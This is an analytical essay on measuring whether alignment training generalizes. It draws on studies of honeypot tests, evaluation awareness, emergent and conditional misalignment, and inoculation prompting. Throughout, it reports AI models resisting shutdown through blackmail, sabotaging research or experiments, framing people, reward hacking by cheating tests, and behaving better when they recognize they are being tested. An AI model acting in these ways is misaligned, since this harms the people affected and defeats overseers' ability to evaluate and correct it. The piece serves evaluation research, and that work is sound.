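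Li and colleagues got a very different result on agentic tests. They trained models on documents explaining the reasons behind a set of written principles, then fine-tuned them on single-turn chats. In tests where an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent this, the misconduct rate fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone brought the rate nearly as low.

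The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The format in Li and colleagues' test was far from the training data, but the topic was close, since the principles dealt specifically with self-preservation. Their models also saw demonstrations of the desired behaviour and did not go through OpenAI's long reasoning training. A single label such as "out-of-distribution" would hide these differences.

### The run with the opposite content

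As a control, OpenAI trained one model on documents about badly behaved AIs. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs matched or beat the plain model on every chat test, with substantial gains on two. But the control also matched or beat the plain model, and on one of those two tests, a benchmark of concern for human well-being, it did better than the model trained on the good documents. Without the control, the results would have suggested that training on documents about well-behaved AIs makes a model behave better.

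The comparison splits the gain into two parts. Let $s_A$ be the score after aligned documents, $s_M$ the score after misaligned documents and $s_0$ the score without either. Then

$$s_A - s_0 = (s_M - s_0) + (s_A - s_M).$$

If $s_A = 79$, $s_M = 78$ and $s_0 = 70$, the total gain is 9 points. The model gains 8 of those points even from documents with the opposite message, so only 1 depends on the message. A claim that the content works should therefore rest on $s_A - s_M$. If the developer only wants to know whether the new model is better than the old one, $s_A - s_0$ is the right number, because it includes gains from any cause.

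OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made questions of AI conduct more prominent to the model, which may have helped it learn good behaviour later. Another possibility is that models with this midtraining are better at noticing when they are being tested. The study can't show which explanation is right. It also can't rule out that training on any extra text would have helped, because the comparison model was given nothing in place of the documents. Baines and colleagues gave their control model the same amount of unrelated text. The most informative design would compare models given the intended content, the opposite content, unrelated content and no extra training.

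The opposite content may itself help or harm the model, so it is not a neutral placebo. In the invented example, if the bad documents lowered $s_M$ by 5 points to 65, $s_A - s_M$ would rise to 14 even though the good documents were no better. Evaluators could see where that difference came from by adding a run on unrelated text.

### Preference training under domain shift

A failure to carry over can also be an artefact of the comparison. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared five methods of preference training on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Preference training teaches a model from people's judgements about which answers are better. In one experiment they trained the models to summarize informal Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. In another they trained on answers to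 engineering questions and tested on cooking questions. An AI judge compared each output with one written by a person, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the model won.

The table gives Llama's summarization results after training only on Reddit data. All five preference methods started from the supervised fine-tuned model. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, show each win rate minus the untrained model's.

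| Model | Reddit | News | Drop | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | +14.6 | +20.1 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | +44.9 | +42.1 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | +36.1 | +35.1 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | +16.0 | +19.3 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | +17.6 | +42.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | −0.7 | +43.7 |

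DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed set of judged answers. With GRPO and PPO, the model writes new answers during training and a second model scores them. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the methods with fixed data generalize poorly, citing a drop of 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO.

The last two columns suggest instead that DPO's drop is large mainly because it did so well on Reddit. The untrained model already did 29 points worse on news than on Reddit, perhaps because the human-written news summaries were harder to beat. DPO kept nearly all of its gain over that model, and on news it finished within two points of GRPO and PPO.

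A claim about DPO itself needs the fine-tuned model as its baseline, because DPO started from that model. Against this baseline, DPO added 30.3 points on Reddit and 22.0 on news, so its gain was about a quarter smaller on news. GRPO added 3.0 points on Reddit and 22.7 on news.

A small drop can be just as misleading. After fine-tuning and DPO on engineering questions, Llama's win rate rose 6.1 points on engineering, from 54.6% to 60.7%, but only 0.1 points on cooking, from 61.4% to 61.5%. Without the untrained model's scores, the transfer would look perfect. The judge may also have been too generous, since it often accepted answers that treated cooking as an engineering problem.

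OLMo's win rate on Reddit summarization was 40.7% after fine-tuning and DPO, slightly below the untrained model's 41.8%. Because there was no gain on Reddit, the training domain, the news result can't show whether a gain would have carried over.

The highest win rate on news, 83.4%, came from a Llama model trained on news summaries written by a larger model. This result shows that training on the new domain works, but news was no longer a held-out domain for that model. The main table has no confidence intervals, so small differences in it may be due to chance.

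### Four readings of a held-out result

Evaluators can sort every held-out result into one of four readings using its confidence interval and the smallest gain that matters, which the homework company set at 10 percentage points. The examples below are all invented and start from a baseline correction rate of 40%. The first three use 400 conversations per model, and the last uses 100.

| Reading | Where the 95% interval lies | Example |
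|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Wholly above +10 | The rate rises to 62%: +22 points, interval +15 to +29 |
| No meaningful effect | Wholly between −10 and +10, and not wholly below zero | The rate rises to 41%: +1 point, interval −6 to +8 |
| Reversed | Wholly below zero | The rate falls to 26%: −14 points, interval −20 to −8 |
| Inconclusive | Anywhere else | The rate rises to 48%: +8 points, interval −6 to +22 |

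If the effect *carries over*, the domain counts as a success and the company can name it in its claim. The headline should report the 22-point gain from the held-out domain, not a larger gain from arithmetic.

*No meaningful effect* counts as a failure in that domain. The company should report that failure in the headline next to any successes and move the arithmetic gain to the secondary results. Before attributing the failure to the held-out domain's distance from the training domain, it should check that the intervention worked in the training domain.

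A *reversed* result is also a failure, but the company must report it as harm. If the only test were whether the gain reached 10 points, a loss of 14 and a gain of 1 would look the same. Bakman and colleagues' gender results are clearly reversed. The rate of misaligned answers rose by 28 to 48 points on 1,000 questions, where sampling error is about three points.

If a result is *inconclusive*, the domain neither passes nor fails, but the company can't drop it from the list. It should publish the interval and either run a larger test or narrow its claim. An interval from +5 to +19 is also inconclusive, because the gain is real but may be smaller than the company promised. An interval from −15 to +5 leaves open whether the training did harm, but it rules out a gain of 10 points, so the domain fails under the registered rule.

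Researchers often confuse an inconclusive result with evidence of no meaningful effect. OpenAI reports that the three agentic averages were "not significantly different". That could describe a narrow confidence interval around zero, which would be good evidence that the documents made no difference, or a wide one, which would leave the question open.

Intervals can also be too narrow if evaluators compute them from the test conversations alone, because this leaves out the variation between training runs. Baines and colleagues mostly trained one copy per condition and list this as a limitation, while Li and colleagues trained four for their main results. The homework company plans to train three copies, and its intervals should reflect the differences between them.

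Requiring success in every domain makes a false success less likely, but it also makes a true one harder to show. If the training works in all three domains and each test has an 80% chance of showing it, the chance that all three tests show it is about 51%, assuming they are independent. The company should therefore plan larger tests than it would need for a single domain. If the larger tests each have a 93% chance, the chance that all three succeed rises to about 80%.

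## Training on test-like scenarios: lower scores without broader improvement

Suppose the homework company's training has no effect on medicine, so the team adds 500 conversations about painkillers and vitamins to the training data. The next medicine score will almost certainly be higher. But medicine is now in the training domain, along with arithmetic, and the company knows no more than before about how the assistant handles other subjects. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried the same kind of remedy on a more serious fault, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

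### The dilemmas and the training data

The fault appeared in tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma. In the best-known one, the model works as an assistant at an invented company. It learns that it will be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. In two other tests, the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Researchers call such tests honeypots because each contains bait the model should leave alone.

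Kutasov and colleagues ran their training experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which the assistant has a strong goal and sees an unethical way to reach it. They collected the model's responses, discarded those in which it acted unethically, and trained on about 10,000 of the rest. Although these examples closely resembled the tests, the misconduct rate fell only to 15%.

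The researchers then changed how they produced the examples. While collecting responses, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and to argue openly against an unjust rule but leave the decision to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas the old ones had often just ignored the bait. After this training, the misconduct rate fell to about 3%.

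In a different dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to respond faster while people keep control. The assistant has nothing of its own at stake in this example and no tools it could misuse.

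| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, model declines the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, model also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The honeypot tests can't distinguish between the last two rows, so the group used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one AI model plays out many scenarios with the model under test and another grades its conduct. They report the result as a ranking, with the model trained on advice having the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of Sonnet 4 and the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. They write that the test-like training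 "did not reduce" misalignment on these held-out measures, but also that it did not "substantially" reduce misalignment in general. The second wording allows for a small improvement. To decide between them, readers need the size of the difference and its confidence interval.

The advice data may also have done better partly because Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should think and act. When the researchers left out that step, the misconduct rate in the honeypot tests was 19%. The test-like examples were not rewritten this way, so the two datasets differ in both the kind of situation and the quality of the answers. Rewriting both sets in the same way would make the comparison cleaner.

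### Partial success, null or harm

If the score is the share of runs without misconduct, training on the largest test-like dataset has a target effect $E_T$ of about 21 points. The three tests count as the training domain because the developers built the training data to resemble them. The automated assessment is the held-out domain, where the effect $E_H$ is small or zero.

Whether this is a partial success depends on the claim. If Anthropic had set out only to stop blackmail in scenarios of this kind, the training succeeded. But Kutasov and colleagues regard the honeypots as samples of a much broader failure, and say that training on them probably fixes the symptom and leaves the underlying problem. For the broader claim, the automated assessment is the primary result, and the honeypot gain is a secondary result, marked as trained-on. If the effect on the automated assessment had a narrow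 interval around zero, the verdict would be "no meaningful effect". Since only a ranking is available, the verdict is closer to "inconclusive".

There is also a harm, though it falls on the evaluators. The model need not behave worse than before, but its developers have lost a way of finding out how it behaves. Kutasov and colleagues call the training risky for this reason. Invented figures show how much a test can lose. Suppose that a broadly well-behaved model has a 95% chance of passing the honeypot tests and a broadly misaligned one has a 20% chance. An evaluator who starts out undecided between the two should be 83% confident in the model after a pass:

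$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.20} \approx 0.83.$$

If training on scenarios like the test raises the chance of passing to 99% for an aligned model and 97% for a misaligned one, a pass leaves the evaluator 51% confident that the model is aligned, almost where they started. A failure would still be informative, because the misaligned model is three times as likely to fail, but failures are now rare.

A test can also stop distinguishing between methods without any training on test-like scenarios. After Li and colleagues trained one of their models on enough single-turn chats with written reasoning, it showed almost no misconduct with or without the documents about principles, so the test could no longer be used to rank the two methods. Passing is still evidence of generalization in this case, whereas after test-like training it mostly shows that the model learned its training data.

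Anthropic's released models fit this account, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic trained only two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the honeypot scenarios. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's safety report on the model, reports that Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively in two of about 52,000 honeypot runs. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. But it scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audit. These models differ in much besides the honeypot data, so only the experiments on Sonnet 4 can isolate the data's effect.

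Kutasov and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the alternatives. Besides the advice data, they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. These cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though they depicted nothing like the tests. Seven months later, a member of the company's interpretability team was less confident. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, but Lindsey sees the company's attempts at first hand. Developers should assume that a new intervention works only near its training data until a held-out test shows otherwise.

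### When training on the test distribution is sensible

Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow faults. If a model gives in to one specific jailbreak, they think it is sensible to train directly on that jailbreak. The developer is then claiming an improvement only on the kind of prompt the test contains. An attacker who uses the jailbreak will send prompts like those in the training data, so a low score on new examples of it is evidence of the improvement the developer wants.

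It can be hard to tell beforehand whether a fault is narrow. An engineer could easily have treated blackmail in a fictional company as a single, specific bug. Optimizing directly against a test also sometimes reduces faults outside it. Chen and colleagues let AI agents tune training methods against public benchmarks for faults such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced these faults on a hidden benchmark, in long conversations with an AI auditor, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Training towards a test can therefore bring broader improvement, but checking for it requires other tests.

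### Models that recognize the test

Test-like training may also spoil a test by helping the model recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the study that introduced the blackmail scenario, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

The effect on a score is easy to work out. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test. Its overall misconduct rate is

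$$r = a\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the test runs where it recognizes the test and in 30% of those where it doesn't. If it recognizes the test in 20% of runs, the measured misbehavior rate is 24.4%. If an intervention raises recognition to 80% of runs and changes nothing else, the measured rate drops to 7.6%. In real use, where there is no test to recognize, the rate could still be 30%.

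Something like this may have affected Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the automated audit transcripts, the model refused or remarked that the situation looked like a test or a trick. Anthropic cannot fully explain this, but expects that it is connected to the model's expanded safety training, which covered behaviours similar to some of those tested. Two outside groups found the same tendency. In scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. The nonprofit Apollo Research found unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. It could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low deception rate.

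Anthropic also examined the model's internal signals. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how signals for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. This is better evidence than a count of the model's remarks about tests, because the researchers changed the model's awareness and observed the effect on its behaviour.

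Awareness of being tested probably does not account for most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. The UK institute found that the model acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4, a fall of about 47%. The share of runs with remarks about tests rose by about 13 percentage points. Even if the model had behaved perfectly in all of those additional runs, misconduct would have fallen by only about 14%, provided those runs were no riskier than average. This estimate is rough, since the two figures may come from different sets of scenarios and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic argues that the scenarios that drew such remarks were obviously odd, that many subtler ones drew none, and that early versions behaved no differently in pilot use. The blogger Zvi reaches a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, noting that the model also improved in situations it could just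 as easily meet in deployment.

However, Anthropic did not publish the full results of its honeypot tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it had little trust in them. According to the model's system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Haiku 4.5 often said in all three kinds of scenario that it was being tested. The tests were many variants of three core stories, so Anthropic expected the model to recognize them even when it didn't say so.

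Later system cards report mixed trends in how often models mention being tested, along with signs that they recognize tests without saying so. According to a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model mentioned tests less than Opus 4.5 did but could often silently tell them from real use. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more than Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview did, although a second measurement suggested the opposite. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models and that the model's internal signals largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour up to then.

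The newest figures, from November 2026, are for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal signals reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Such internal measurements matter more as models say less about their reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card barely indicates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

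A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave better. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a simulated research job that included an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model, and also secretly sabotaged the experiment most often. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it suspected a test and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are far too small to show an effect either way, but they don't support the idea that a suspicious model always behaves well.

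Evaluators should treat a rise in the model's awareness of being tested as a side effect of the intervention, and measure it on both the baseline and the changed model using the same prompts. They should also report misconduct separately for runs with and without signs of awareness. This comparison is not conclusive, since the runs a model recognizes as tests may be the more contrived ones. Evaluators with access to the model's internals can repeat the test with the internal signals of awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did. If most of the gain disappears, it should not count towards the target effect.

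### What to do with a spoiled test

The simplest option is to retire the test, as Anthropic largely did for Haiku 4.5. This keeps a misleading score out of the main results, but it prevents comparison with earlier models, and an old fault could return unnoticed. It also gives developers an excuse to drop any test their models fail. Developers should therefore publish the name of the retired test, its last trustworthy score, and the reason for retiring it. They should also keep running the test internally, because a model that fails scenarios like those it trained on has an obvious problem.

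Marking scores from models trained on test-like scenarios takes almost no effort and keeps the series of scores intact. Each model needs its own mark. Anthropic reports perfect scores on the blackmail test for Claude models since Haiku 4.5, but Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios and the later models had not, so the later models' scores are better evidence of generalization. It also helps to state how much test-like data the model saw, how closely those data resembled the test, and whether the developers used the test to choose between methods. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the honeypot tests, so even the low score after advice training is partly due to selection, although the advice looked nothing like the tests.

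Sometimes a developer can correct a compromised score. In the revised card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a result on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. For a version with several agents, the company blocked the leaks and reran 11 problems, of which 8 were still correct. Such corrections work when contamination affects particular items, but training on test-like scenarios affects every item, so the developer can't fix the score by correcting individual results.

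A sealed replacement restores what the old test measured, but it takes more work because someone outside the training team has to write new scenarios, keep them secret, and log every use. In January 2026, Anthropic added 70 scenarios to Petri, its open-source auditing tool, along with measures to make the simulations more realistic. But the developers of later models can train on anything public, deliberately or by collecting it from the web. Kutasov and colleagues could rule this out for their own experiments because Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had finished their first stage of training before the blackmail study came out. The new test should differ from the training data in topic and format as well as wording, since a new set of blackmail emails would be a poor replacement if the training data were full of them.

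In the simulated research job, which is one such replacement, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. It was one of the models with a perfect blackmail score. The 95% interval is about 43% to 82%, which is enough to show that the behaviour recurs. The scenario is not a fair basis for ranking models, because Lynch and colleagues developed it mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and may have missed a version that would make another model fail. An evaluator measuring an intervention with a new test has to run the baseline on it too, because the old baseline score came from different questions.

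Evaluators can also examine real use, where there is no staged scenario for the model to recognize. While staff tried out early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for programming, Anthropic had another model check about 10% of the new model's actions, and found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models. OpenAI has made similar comparisons with production data. But real conversations raise privacy questions, and most give the model no strong incentive to misbehave. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a developer has to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Finding no faults in 1,000 conversations would therefore be very weak evidence about rare behaviour such as blackmail, although it could be good evidence about common behaviour such as flattery.

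The homework company could reasonably keep the medicine conversations as a marked regression check and have an outside teacher write sealed conversations on two subjects the team has never discussed. After release, the company could have teachers review a sample of real chats, with the pupils' consent.

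## Failures that appear only when prompts resemble the training data

Anthropic's honeypot tests lost much of their value because they were too similar to the training data, but other tests mislead because they are too different from it. Suppose a supplier slipped dangerous advice into the chemistry conversations that the homework company used to train its assistant. The company notices, trains the assistant on thousands of good answers, and finds that it behaves well in ordinary chats. The assistant may still give dangerous advice whenever a pupil mentions chemistry.

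The best-studied failure of this kind is *conditional misalignment*, a form of emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue related to the training, such as a topic, format or phrase. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that narrow training data can cause. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

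*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment. A developer can dilute the bad data with good data, train on good data afterwards, or use *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is wanted or acceptable. All three worked on standard test questions but left some misalignment that prompts resembling the training data could bring back.

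### Dilution and later training

In one experiment, the group wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on datasets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then wrote a second version of each of the eight open-ended questions that researchers normally use to detect emergent misalignment, adding a reference to fish or the sea.

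After training on the 20% mix, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry". The rate also rose from zero to 8.7% when a bored user was on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and from zero to 1.4% when a dinner party with historical figures served seafood. These rates are low, and the last one is based on a handful of answers. The appendix shows that GPT-4.1 already gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions at the 10% mix, although the main text gives a rate of zero for ordinary questions at every mix.

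The effect was much larger with insecure code. Here the group mixed ordinary helpful conversations in with the code and left the test questions unchanged. The cue was a standing instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look like a coding task.

| Insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue |
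|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the cue, cutting the insecure code from 90% of the mix to 20% lowered the misalignment rate by only about a tenth in GPT-4o and a little over a quarter in GPT-4.1. Anyone who looked only at the columns without the cue would wrongly conclude that even a little good data solves the problem.

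The average rate of misaligned answers over the eight questions rises steadily with the share of insecure code, but not every question follows this trend. When a user offers to fulfil the model's one wish, more insecure code can mean fewer misaligned answers. On some questions the rate peaks at a middle share, and on others it jumps once the share passes a threshold. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares (20%, 50% and 90%), and the confidence intervals at peak and trough did not overlap. An evaluator who tests a single mix with one or two questions could therefore get the trend backwards.

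Training on good data afterwards worked better. The group took GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 helpful conversations. Without the cue, misaligned answers nearly vanished. With it, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%. The test collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from three training runs, so this is about ten misaligned answers in 2,400, and they were concentrated in two questions. The original GPT-4o gave none, so some misalignment remained, but far less than after dilution. Saying that all three remedies "hide" misalignment leaves out this difference.

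### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples and removes it before testing. The instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used this to reduce emergent misalignment from insecure code, but found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

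Dubiński and colleagues found that even more harmless prompts can trigger the failure. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and then tested it with prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The inoculated models gave misaligned answers under several such prompts, while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not.

Another experiment's training data included 90 questions and answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as favourite composer, among 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 examples shared an unusual answer format, and models trained on this data sometimes said their name was Hitler when a test question used the same format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The table shows how often the models called themselves Hitler when test questions used this format.

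| Model | No system prompt | Inoculation prompt present |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without inoculation | 31% | 0% |
| Trained with inoculation | almost never | nearly 100% |

The paper compares the nearly 100% figure with the 31% figure and concludes that inoculation can leave a conditional fault stronger than the original one. Comparing the models under the same prompt makes inoculation look worse. That prompt suppressed the fault in the models trained without inoculation, so inoculation created the fault that appears under it.

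Other prompts were less predictable. "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered the persona at rates from 0% to 90% in different training runs, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered it, although it means the opposite of the inoculation prompt. But when the group repeated the experiment with a different inoculation prompt, only that prompt and close paraphrases of it triggered the persona. Evaluators therefore can't assume that one inoculation prompt will behave like another.

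Some evidence suggests that the best inoculation prompts will also be the strongest triggers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how strongly each candidate prompt drew out the bad behaviour before training. In four settings, this correlated with how well the prompt worked as an inoculation, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment in normal use also triggered it most strongly when he added them back.

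Two features of commercial training seem to help, namely training on the model's own answers and including written reasoning in the examples. After GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers, restoring the inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate dropped from 6.3% to 3.1% when its training examples included written reasoning. Moving inoculation to an earlier stage of training doesn't remove the weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), cues that resembled the training prompts raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to as much as 0.51 on in-distribution tests, and from 0.17 to as much as 0.37 on out-of-distribution tests.

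### Good behaviour in chat, misconduct in agentic tasks

Anthropic found a similar pattern in a setting much closer to how it trains its products. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that allowed *reward hacking*, or getting the reward by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test can fail. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

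The company then gave such models ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. According to the summary by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones. Inoculation prompting cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. The tests behind those reductions left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the models behave when a prompt resembles it.

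The chat-like tests resembled the safety training and not the tasks where the model learned to cheat, while the agentic tests were the reverse. The safety training may simply have failed to generalize to agentic tasks. Or something in those tasks may have triggered what the model learned while cheating. Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by adding a coding cue to chat questions and testing agentic tasks that involve no code.

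The UK AI Security Institute has reproduced part of this work with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families on coding problems with similar loopholes. Most learned to cheat, but cheating led to misalignment only inconsistently. They did no further training after the reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't test whether chat-style safety training leaves agentic misconduct in place.

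Golechha and colleagues' results show that an average misalignment rate can obscure large differences between tests. One version of Olmo-7B averaged 12.8% over six tests, but its rate was 2.5% on the standard chat questions and 65% on a test in which a trading assistant can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules. The four rates they list for this model add up to 77 points, which accounts for the whole average, so the rates on the other two tests must have been about zero. They call the average "not ideal" unless misalignment rises on every test.

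Inoculation prompting gave unclear results in their experiments, and some of the highest misconduct rates came from inoculated models. But they trained only one model per prompt, with a setting that they later found may suppress emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, had more success with Llama-3.3-70B and five training runs per condition. Their inoculated models learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny also tried to provide the same protection in advance by training a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to endorse that view in conversation, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without those documents.

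### When the remedy weakens everything

Even a low score without the cue may not show that inoculation reduces bad behaviour specifically. An ordinary fine-tuned model sees similar prompts in training and testing, but an inoculated model trains with an extra instruction and takes the test without it, which widens the gap between training and test. If what a model learns carries over less across a wider gap, bad behaviour will fall, but so will any good behaviour that the same data taught.

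In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and nielsrolf (2026) looked for this effect in seven setups from earlier papers. They replaced the inoculation prompt with sentences unrelated to the bad behaviour, such as a fact about honey or the planet Venus. In most setups, at least one of these sentences also suppressed some of what the model had learned. In the insecure-code setup, using different neutral system prompts for training and testing was enough to reduce emergent misalignment.

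They also tried thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so that the model could not tie its behaviour to one fixed phrase. In one setup, the data taught a model the desired habit of answering in French and an undesired playfulness. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both. With the rewordings, most of the French came back and the playfulness rose only slightly. With insecure code, however, rewording removed the benefit of inoculation altogether.

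An irrelevant prompt can serve as a control, much as the documents about badly behaved AIs did in OpenAI's midtraining study. Suppose that, in tests without any of these prompts, the rate of bad behaviour is 30% after ordinary training, 18% after training with an irrelevant prompt and 6% after inoculation. Inoculation appears to remove 24 percentage points, but the irrelevant prompt also removes 12, so only the other 12 depend on the inoculation prompt's content. Evaluators should calculate the same split for a behaviour they want to keep. If that behaviour drops just as much, inoculation has mostly prevented the model from generalizing at all.

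The split is only approximate. In a setup with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the learned traits carry over more strongly, which would make the irrelevant prompt's part negative. Using several irrelevant prompts is therefore better than using one. Riché and nielsrolf also trained only one model per data point. They do not think the confound invalidates earlier results. They think that inoculation that works well mostly acts on the bad trait, and that the confound inflates its apparent effect by an amount that varies between setups.

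### Scoring with and without the cue

Dubiński and colleagues don't want developers to abandon the remedies, because they often eliminate misalignment in ordinary conversations and also lower the rate when a cue is present. The Hitler persona is an exception, but other experiments support their view. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on bad advice about security, law or medicine. As a remedy, they mixed in generic examples of good answers, one for every five bad ones. Their cue was a sentence in which the user described a situation from the relevant field without requesting anything. An unrelated question followed.

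| Share of misaligned answers | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy, no cue | 36.0% | 37.7% | 34.4% |
| Generic good examples, no cue | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| No remedy, cue present | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Generic good examples, cue present | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| ContextLift, cue present | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Without the cue, the generic examples removed 84% to 95% of the misaligned answers. With the cue, they removed 70% in security but only 23% in medicine. These lower figures may still overstate the benefit, because the rates cover only coherent answers, and about 40% of the cued answers from the models without a remedy were incoherent. So the reply by Dubiński and colleagues is right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the domain.

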